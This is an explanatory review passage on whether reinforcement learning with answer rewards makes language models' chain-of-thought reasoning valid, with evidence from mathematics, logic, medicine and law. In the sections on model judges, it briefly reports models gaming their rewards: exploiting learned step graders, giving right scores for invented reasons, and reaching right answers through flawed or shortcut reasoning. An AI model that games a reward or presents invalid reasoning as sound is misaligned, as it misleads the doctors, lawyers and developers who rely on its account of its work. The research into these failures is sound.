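Much of the evidence comes from a dispute over whether this training teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models after reinforcement learning with their base models, the same models before that training. It used Pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $K$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

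The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but slightly narrows the range of problems it can solve.

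A base model could get many of these late successes by luck, so Yue and colleagues read some of the chains. They chose school arithmetic problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On hard competition problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. This is good evidence that base models can reason validly, but it doesn't show how often they do. If training raised the share of valid chains from 1% to 60%, a check for one valid chain among many would not detect the change. These results are therefore compatible with the theorem.

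Wen and colleagues replied with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If a model writes $G$ solutions to a problem and $C$ of them have the right answer, the usual estimate is

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ solutions picked at random from the $G$ are all wrong. CoT-Pass@K replaces $C$ with $D$, the number of solutions with both a right answer and a correct chain.

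DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of the base model Qwen2.5-32B trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. On the AIME competition problems of 2024 and 2025, it stayed ahead of the base model on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better test because they were published after the base model's training data was collected. The difference was small on two easier collections, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva.

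One of the base model's AIME solutions counts as a success under Pass@K but not under the stricter measure. The task was to find the greatest number that is always below the square of the diagonal $BD$ in a rhombus whose corners lie on the curve $x^2/20 - y^2/24 = 1$ and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model wrote that the rhombus must be a square, which is false. For a square, the squared diagonal would be 960, but the model also misplaced a point, which halved the result to 480, the right answer.

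### How far to trust the small judge

To grade so many chains, Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of a newer version of R1. It graded each chain three times, and they reported results for chains that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. A model that rereads the same chain is likely to repeat its mistake, so requiring three passes probably removes fewer flawed chains than it would if the mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, a judge that wrongly passes 20% of flawed chains would pass only 0.8% of them all three times. In tests by Wu and colleagues, even the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528 judged reasoning models' solutions unreliably.

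A lenient judge would not easily explain the trained model's lead at high $K$. If the judge passed every chain, CoT-Pass@K would equal Pass@K, on which the base model catches up, so leniency should shrink the lead. Excessive strictness is a more serious concern. The judge's instructions count missing steps as errors, so a terse but valid solution, like chain (d) about Anne, could fail. If the base model writes more tersely than the trained one, part of the lead reflects completeness rather than validity. Wen and colleagues checked the judge by hand on some of the hardest problems, which helps, but a sample of hard cases can't rule out this bias.

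Later work has also questioned whether base models really overtake their trained versions when given enough attempts. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. By his statistical test, only one was overtaken by its base model, and only narrowly. None was after he corrected for running several tests. The limit on response length also distorted the comparison, because unfinished responses count as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31% of its responses, compared with 12% for its trained version.

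With a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, two small trained models fell behind their base model at somewhere between 11 and about 60 attempts per problem. Two larger ones showed no clear loss. Yang traced the losses to the 2% to 3% of problems on which a trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. On most of the problems with a repeated wrong answer, the trained model still failed when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from. He graded only answers, but the result shows that training on right answers can entrench a bad line of reasoning on some problems while improving the average.

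### What happens to the steps during training

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B and had the judge grade chains during training. Among responses with right answers, the share with correct chains rose throughout. After 180 training steps, the model got nearly all of the easier training questions right, but many of those chains still had flaws. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with correct chains.

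Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on similar problems and used a larger judge. The model's accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers came from flawed chains throughout training.

The theorem can hold even if the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30%. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60%. The share of all responses that are right and free of flaws then rises from 14% to 42%, so the model produces more valid chains. But the share that are right and flawed also triples, from 6% to 18%. A user who sees only right answers would find the reasoning no more reliable than before.

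Results on logic puzzles follow this pattern closely. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by rewarding right answers on ProverQA, a collection of synthetic first-order logic problems. On the hard problems, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, and the share of responses with both a right answer and valid reasoning rose from 9.0% to 22.0%. But among the right answers alone, the share with valid reasoning rose only from 20% to 24%. If all the other responses are counted as invalid, $\beta$, the share of invalid chains that reach a right answer, rose from 41% to 89%, which left valid chains with almost no advantage in earning the reward.

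The trained model's mistakes suggest that such a high $\beta$ comes from guessing plausible conclusions. In one problem, Alvaro faces adversity and either stays motivated or pursues his goals. The model concluded that he overcame the challenge, which is how such stories usually go but doesn't follow from the premises. It could not have guessed this way in a puzzle about wumpuses, which are invented and have no familiar story.

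Other evidence is more favourable to answer rewards. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model, with answer rewards or on worked examples. Answer rewards generally did more to reduce arithmetic and copying mistakes, and especially mistakes in deriving probabilities, according to a model judge. The problems ask for calculated probabilities, which are hard to guess, so $\beta$ should be low.

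The theorem would predict this dependence on the task, and Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found a similar one across 40 kinds of puzzle. They tested whether a second model could work out the answer from the chain alone as well as it could with the question in view. A chain that fails this test is too vague to check, though one that passes may still have steps missing. After training that rewarded only right answers, Qwen2.5-3B did worse on the test for 17 of the 40. On matrix puzzles, for example, the model learned shortcuts, and its chains shrank to vague plans. The chains improved reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points.

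Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without writing any reasoning. On the puzzles where its chains had been least informative, accuracy rose about as much as it had with reasoning. The reward evidently improves the reasoning mainly when the model needs reasoning to answer correctly. Training first on a small number of good worked solutions, or adding a reward for informative chains, largely fixed the problem of uninformative chains.

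### Rewarding the steps themselves

The most direct remedy is to make the reward depend on validity. Chen and colleagues did this with a method called PRoSFI, which uses a theorem prover during training. The model reasons in English and then lists its steps in a fixed format. Each entry gives a conclusion in formal logic, the rule used, and the premises or earlier steps it depends on, of which there must be fewer than five. The prover tests whether each conclusion follows from the statements it cites, so chain (c) about Anne would fail. The response then earns one of four rewards:

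- 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct
- 0 if the format is wrong

In the earlier example, with $p = 0.3$, this changes the mean reward to 0.40 and the standard deviation to 0.37. A valid chain with a right answer then has an advantage of +1.60, while the advantage of an invalid chain with a right answer drops from +0.90 to −0.26. If a group contains no valid chains, those with right answers still have a higher advantage than those with wrong answers, so a weak model can still learn early in training.

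The table shows results on ProverQA's hard problems and on a harder set that Chen and colleagues made. "Valid too" means the answer was right and a model judge found the reasoning valid. In the third row, the model had to write complete Lean proofs alongside its reasoning.

| Training | Hard: right | Hard: valid too | Extra-hard: right | Extra-hard: valid too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 9.0% | – | – |
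| Reward for answers | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Reward for Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

PRoSFI left accuracy on the hard problems almost unchanged but more than tripled the share of responses that were also valid. It had a similar but smaller effect on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On puzzles with eight characters, validity rose from 48% to 81%. Lean proofs helped less because a model of this size rarely wrote working proofs, and the working proofs often consisted of a single automatic command unrelated to the English reasoning.

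The judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Chen and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with all ten verdicts on the answer-trained model and found the ten on PRoSFI slightly too strict. Five of the ten PRoSFI chains contained an invalid deduction, more than a 76% validity rate would suggest, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The prover also checks only the formal list, which may leave out parts of the English reasoning. Because the answer-trained model did not have to list its steps and their sources, some of PRoSFI's lead may come from the difference in format.

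*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its system, Proof-R1, checks and rewards each step separately, and lets later steps build only on conclusions that have passed the check. Only the steps that a right answer depends on get credit for it. When the researchers removed the step check but kept the rest of the method, including the format, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hard ProverQA problems was 90.3%, close to the full system's 92.6%. But its pass rate on the strictest check of its steps was only 57.7%, compared with 90.2% for the full system.

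The improvement carried over to other collections. After training on ProverQA, the rate at which steps followed from their stated sources rose from 64% to 83% on FOLIO and from 77% to 98% on ProofWriter. By contrast, training on written proofs lowered the rate on ProofWriter to 65%, although it had made the small Llama model's reasoning in FineLogic more valid on familiar kinds of puzzle.

Both systems depend on problems that already come with formal premises, because a mistranslated premise would cause them to reward invalid steps and penalize valid ones. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also avoids translation, by training models that write their proofs in Lean. Lean reports which command in a proof fails, and the training uses these reports to reward individual steps. Most questions people ask a model have no formal version, so these methods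 don't yet apply to them.

### When a model grades the steps

Developers have to use a model to judge steps written in ordinary prose, which is riskier in training than in testing. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that learned step graders can be biased and that the model being trained can learn to exploit them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes a wide range of step rewards, based on model judges, matching of intermediate values and measures of uncertainty, none of which helped on its two deductive datasets.

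Ding and colleagues had more success with a milder approach. They trained a small model to find flawed chains among right answers, because existing small models flagged trivial things such as unsimplified fractions. A right answer with a clean chain scored 1, a right answer with a flawed chain scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −1. Under this scheme, training encourages flawed chains while wrong answers outnumber clean solutions, and discourages them once clean solutions are more common. This lowered the share of flawed chains and improved accuracy on competition mathematics. Penalizing flawed chains as heavily as wrong answers from the start had slowed early progress, which suggests that flawed chains with right answers are useful to a model that can't yet produce valid ones.

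Proofs need such a judge most, since they often have no final answer to reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to match experts' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for written proofs. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons, just as a model rewarded only for its answers can reach a right answer through invalid steps. So they trained a second model to check whether the flaws the verifier reported were real. Their proof-writing model, trained with the verifier's scores as its reward, earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders. The best human score was 90. The model reached its score by refining a pool of 64 candidate proofs for up to 16 rounds, so the result doesn't show how often its first attempt is valid.

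## What this means for high-stakes use

Training with a verifier can teach a model to write steps that follow from one another. Doctors, lawyers and lenders also need to know whether the premises are true, and they have to be able to check an answer before acting on it. If the answer turns out to be wrong, someone has to find the step that failed and decide who was responsible, such as the person who took the patient's history, the model's developer or the doctor who approved the plan. An answer without its reasoning doesn't show them where to look. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians view AI diagnosis, found them unlikely to adopt a model's conclusion in high-risk cases without a transparent justification.

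*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes the standard layout lawyers use for such justifications. The lawyer states the issue, the rule, how the rule applies to the facts, and the conclusion, so a reader can see which part is wrong. In finance, many of the steps are arithmetic that a program can redo, but a loan decision also depends on guesses about an applicant's future income.

Clinicians judge reasoning steps on more than logical validity. Under the grading instructions in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), a step is correct only if it is clinically appropriate, agrees with the case and includes any qualification that would change its meaning. Graders mark a plausible step "uncertain" if it leaves out an important qualifier.

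### Valid steps from false or missing premises

Suppose a patient has a sore throat and a positive test for a streptococcal infection. A model writes that amoxicillin suits people with this infection who are not allergic to penicillin, that the patient is not allergic, and that amoxicillin therefore suits her. The argument is valid, but if she has an unrecorded allergy, the second premise is false and the prescription could kill her. The model probably inferred that she has no allergy because her record lists none, which is a closed-world inference and is not valid in first-order logic. If the model has to state that assumption, the doctor at least knows to ask her whether she is allergic to penicillin.

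Now suppose she has no allergy, and the model reasons that she has a sore throat and all sore throats need antibiotics. The answer is right for her. The next patient's sore throat comes from a virus, and the same reasoning leads to a drug that won't work.

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja et al., 2025) gives a legal example. Marla has left Montana for a two-year course in Denver and may stay there to work. A person's domicile is the state where she lives with the intent to remain indefinitely, and "indefinitely" only requires that she has no definite plans to leave. Marla's domicile is therefore Colorado. Many models choose Montana because the course lasts two years, but a two-year course doesn't imply a definite plan to leave.

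A model could also get Marla's case right by assuming everyone's domicile is wherever they currently live. That rule gives the wrong answer for a classmate who has already accepted a job in Montana that starts after the course ends.

False premises seem to be the main problem when models reason about medical images. For *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), two medical experts graded 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases and found errors in 44 of the steps. The model had misread an image in 34 of those, so only 10 steps (5% of the total) failed for another reason. A theorem prover that checks only the text would miss most of the misreadings. *DL³M* (2025) describes a similar weakness in language models that explain an image classifier's diagnosis, because when the classifier was wrong, the explanation started from a false premise.

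In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still answer correctly after a small change to the question. They took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which a clinician confirmed was now correct. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, while four general models lost between 26 and 38 percentage points. This suggests that the reasoning models relied less on recognising a familiar option. However, the new questions are also harder, because the model has to reject every other option. Bedi and colleagues also graded only the answers, not the reasoning.

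### VeriCoT: finding the premises behind each step

Provers usually need someone to supply the premises. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that looks for them in ordinary text. The system goes through a chain in order and keeps a list, $\mathcal{F}$, of the statements it has accepted so far.

1. A language model translates the step into a formula $F_i$, adding new vocabulary if necessary. If this keeps failing, the step is "untranslatable".
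2. The prover Z3 tests the formula against the list. If the list entails the opposite ($\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \models \neg F_i$), the step is a "contradiction". If the list entails the step, the system accepts it.
3. If the list does neither, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source documents or common sense. The system discards any that clash with the list and combines the rest into $P_i$.
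4. If the step now follows ($\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \cup \{P_i\} \models F_i$), the premises and the step both join the list. If not, the step is "ungrounded".

A chain passes only if every step does. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

| Step in the chain | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the same statement | the question |
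| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | common sense |
| A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | the benefit rules |
| Charlie qualifies | none needed | the earlier steps |

A caseworker can then check the three premises against their sources. Feng and colleagues add that if the second step had put Charlie at 15 or younger, the system would report a contradiction. Strictly, that step would be ungrounded rather than contradictory, because the premise is only that he is at most 18.

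The paper gives an example of each kind of failure. In one, from a ProofWriter puzzle, the chain of thought included the claim that the only animal that eats another is the mouse, which eats the tiger. VeriCoT labeled this claim ungrounded, but it contradicts the puzzle, in which the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT missed the contradiction because its list of premises includes only those that earlier steps needed.

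The contradiction came from BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions. One chain contained the claim that certain pores in cell membranes admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons and the conclusion that the same pores admit large drug polymers. VeriCoT exposed the conflict by adding the premise that such polymers weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

The untranslatable step was a remark in a tax-law chain that there might be "jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's formal language can't express "might". The chain passed after the model revised it and deleted the remark, though a lawyer might have preferred to keep the warning.

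Feng and colleagues tested chains written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model. They define precision as the share of chains passed by VeriCoT that have a right answer, so it does not measure how often VeriCoT judges a step correctly. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Collection | Questions | Chains that passed | Precision | Right answers overall | Right answers among failed chains |
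|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| LegalBench (tax law) | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, chains that pass are much more likely to reach a right answer. On the biomedical and legal collections, passing is little guide to whether the answer is right, and only about 86 biomedical chains and 56 legal ones passed, so the small differences could be chance. The step that finds premises was still essential for coverage, because only 0.6% to 3.3% of chains passed without it.

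Letting the model revise its failed chains raised the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, while accuracy hardly changed. Some chains may have passed because the model found better reasons, and others because it removed a claim, as in the tax example.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT proves only that the formal version of a chain follows from the premises the system inferred. Those premises can be wrong. An optional model judge accepted 94% of the premises VeriCoT drew from the tax-law text but only 84% of those it attributed to common sense.

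### What graders found in the steps

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, January 2026) reported flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of right answers from three general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a size companies can run on their own hardware. The study covers 10,734 chains of thought on school arithmetic, science questions and questions that combine several facts. Three model judges scored each step 0, 0.5 or 1, and a chain counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

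This threshold treats chains of different lengths unequally. One wrong step in an otherwise perfect four-step chain gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed, but in a five-step chain it gives 0.8, which does not. In a manual review of flawed steps, only 14% were invalid inferences, while about 60% were mistakes in calculating or applying facts and 25% were fabrications. In Advani's opening example, a model finds 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The multiplier is wrong, and so is the multiplication (80 × 0.2 is 16), but the two mistakes cancel out. An accounting program that made only the first mistake would get the wrong amount.

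Giving the models the relevant facts improved their steps, while asking them to criticise their own work usually made the steps worse. Advani did not test any reasoning models, so the study can't show whether they have the same problem.

Mishra and colleagues found a similar gap in law. They gave five general models 175 questions on US civil procedure and the relevant rules. GPT-4o answered 73.7% correctly, but a checker also built on GPT-4o flagged errors in 40% of those correct responses. Only 44.5% of all its responses had both a right answer and no flagged error.

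The checker probably exaggerates the problem. Depending on the model, it wrongly flagged between 6% and 14% of the steps that human graders judged error-free, and a single false alarm fails a whole chain. When people graded GPT-4-turbo's answers to 30 of the questions, 15 of its 18 right answers (83%) had error-free steps. The checker put the share of right answers with error-free steps at 58% across all 175 questions. In one published verdict, it penalised a chain for calling Marla's intent somewhat ambiguous, although Mishra and colleagues also call her plans ambiguous.

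Comparisons of reasoning and general models in law have produced mixed results. *CLaw* (2025), which uses Chinese legal cases, gave DeepSeek-R1 83.3 points and GPT-4o 65.8. The score also depends on legal knowledge, so R1 may have scored higher because it knows more Chinese law. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) assessed how well models matched experts' reasoning and how coherent the models' own reasoning was. R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3 on one measure (70.2 against 69.7) and lower on the other (70.7 against 77.4).

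*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025, a different group from FineLogic's) is the largest expert-graded comparison in medicine. Ten medical experts graded twelve models on 500 difficult questions by deciding which steps each question required and counting how many appeared in the model's explanation. R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did substantially better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

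However, the model with the most accurate answers did not have the highest step score. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly, at 69%, but Google's medical model MedGemma-27B had the highest step score, 0.76 out of 1, despite answering only 38% correctly. The step score measures coverage, so it heavily penalizes brevity but does not penalize added false steps. This puts o3 at a disadvantage because the experts could not see its hidden working.

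*MedGuideX* (2026) compared two models' explanations on 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly, so differences in the diagnoses couldn't affect the comparison. Physicians who didn't know which model wrote each explanation still saw differences in quality. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) instead found that the scores for diagnosis and reasoning differed by less than three points in all 3,033 combinations of case and model, and concluded that superficial pattern-matching can't explain the diagnoses. But a high reasoning score required a close match with the expert panel's reasoning, which is hard to achieve with a different diagnosis, so the two scores would tend to correlate anyway.

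In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated models' explanations of predictions based on real hospital records from 1 to 5. In all four tasks, the explanations scored higher for reasoning and completeness (3.9 to 4.6) than for clinical accuracy and safety (2.8 to 4.3). Explanations would score this way if their arguments were well organised but their premises were doubtful.

None of these studies had clinicians or lawyers compare a reasoning model with its matched general model by checking whether each step followed from its stated reasons. The studies support the view that reasoning models give fuller medical explanations, but they provide much less evidence about whether the reasoning is logically valid.

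### Do readers catch the mistakes?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The study had five conditions with 25 people in each.

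| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

This experiment, which the sceptics cite, is only weak evidence that written steps create false trust. Seeing the full working made people much more likely to accept right answers and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points and the two-sided one lowered it by seven, but either difference could be chance, since each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. More worryingly, people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

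Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice specific flaws. Each of 800 participants read one chain of thought that judged whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. When the researchers had planted a contradiction, 69% of readers reported an error, and when they had planted an invented detail, 66% did. Only 39% reported an error when a critical premise or step was missing, compared with 16% when the chain was flawless. The amoxicillin argument is dangerous because it, too, is missing a premise.

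Readers' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on the quality of the reasoning. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" made them less likely to notice errors but did not change how much trust they reported. The participants were online workers judging moral questions. A doctor reading about a familiar disease might notice more omissions than they did, but a busy doctor might skim.

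### Choosing a policy

The simplest policy is to measure how often a model is right and ignore its steps. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. This policy suits any kind of reasoning, even hidden reasoning, and requires no extra work per answer once the testing is done.

But the test cases must resemble the real work. DeepSeek-R1 got 93% of 100 exam-style cases right in *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that it got 64% right on 47 real admission notes from Chinese hospitals. Part of the drop must come from having to name a diagnosis instead of choosing one from a list. With only 47 notes, R1's true accuracy on such notes could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. Showing with 95% confidence that a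 model errs less than 1% of the time takes about 300 cases in a row without a mistake. Even then, a doctor can't tell from the average error rate whether the answer for a particular patient is wrong.

Requiring every step to pass a check flags individual chains that may be wrong, but current checkers reject too many. At VeriCoT's rates, 152 of 1,000 tax-law chains would pass, 20 of them with wrong answers. A person would have to review the other 848, although 668 of them have right answers. Some of those 668 may rest on bad reasons that a lawyer would want to catch, but reviewing the rest would be wasted effort. Newer models should translate steps into formal logic more accurately, which would reduce the waste.

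Even with better translation, a prover can't examine a patient or settle whether a delay was "reasonable" when precedents conflict. In a diagnosis based on likelihoods, it can check the arithmetic but not the starting probabilities. It also can't detect that a chain has left out an issue. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turned 24,000 court judgments into lists of the issues a good analysis should cover. Reinforcement learning with these lists made models' conclusions more accurate, but the models covered fewer of the issues. A check on the written steps alone would record the improvement but miss the drop in coverage.

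The third policy is to have a model propose an answer and a separate verifier accept or reject it. This works best when the verifier uses information or rules that the model can't override, such as a database of drug interactions, the text of a statute, or the Lean proof checker in mathematics. *LegalReasoner* (2025) applies this approach to court cases. Its verifier looks for faulty steps, and a correction procedure links them back to the facts in the case file.

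A second model that reads only the same text is a weaker check. In the medical study by Zhou and colleagues, a judge's scores barely correlated with experts' scores (0.01 to 0.27). Giving the judge the experts' own list of steps raised the correlation to between 0.68 and 0.87, but no such list exists for a new patient. Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Shukla and colleagues propose that a system accept each response, send it for review or abstain, but this wouldn't help if the models were confident in the same wrong answer.

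A human verifier brings outside knowledge but is slow and may not improve the result. Experts took about 62 hours to grade the 500 medical questions, or more than seven minutes each. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, though they may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so it is more likely that a doctor who overrules today's models will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

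For medicine and law, combining these policies seems better than relying on any one of them. A hospital can decide whether to use a model at all by measuring the model's accuracy on the hospital's past cases. Programs can then check doses, dates, sums and whether quotations appear in their cited sources. That leaves the doctor or lawyer more time to check the premises and look for anything the model left out. It also makes responsibility clearer, because a doctor who has confirmed that the patient has no penicillin allergy is answerable for that fact. This is a more realistic duty than approving twenty pages of reasoning.
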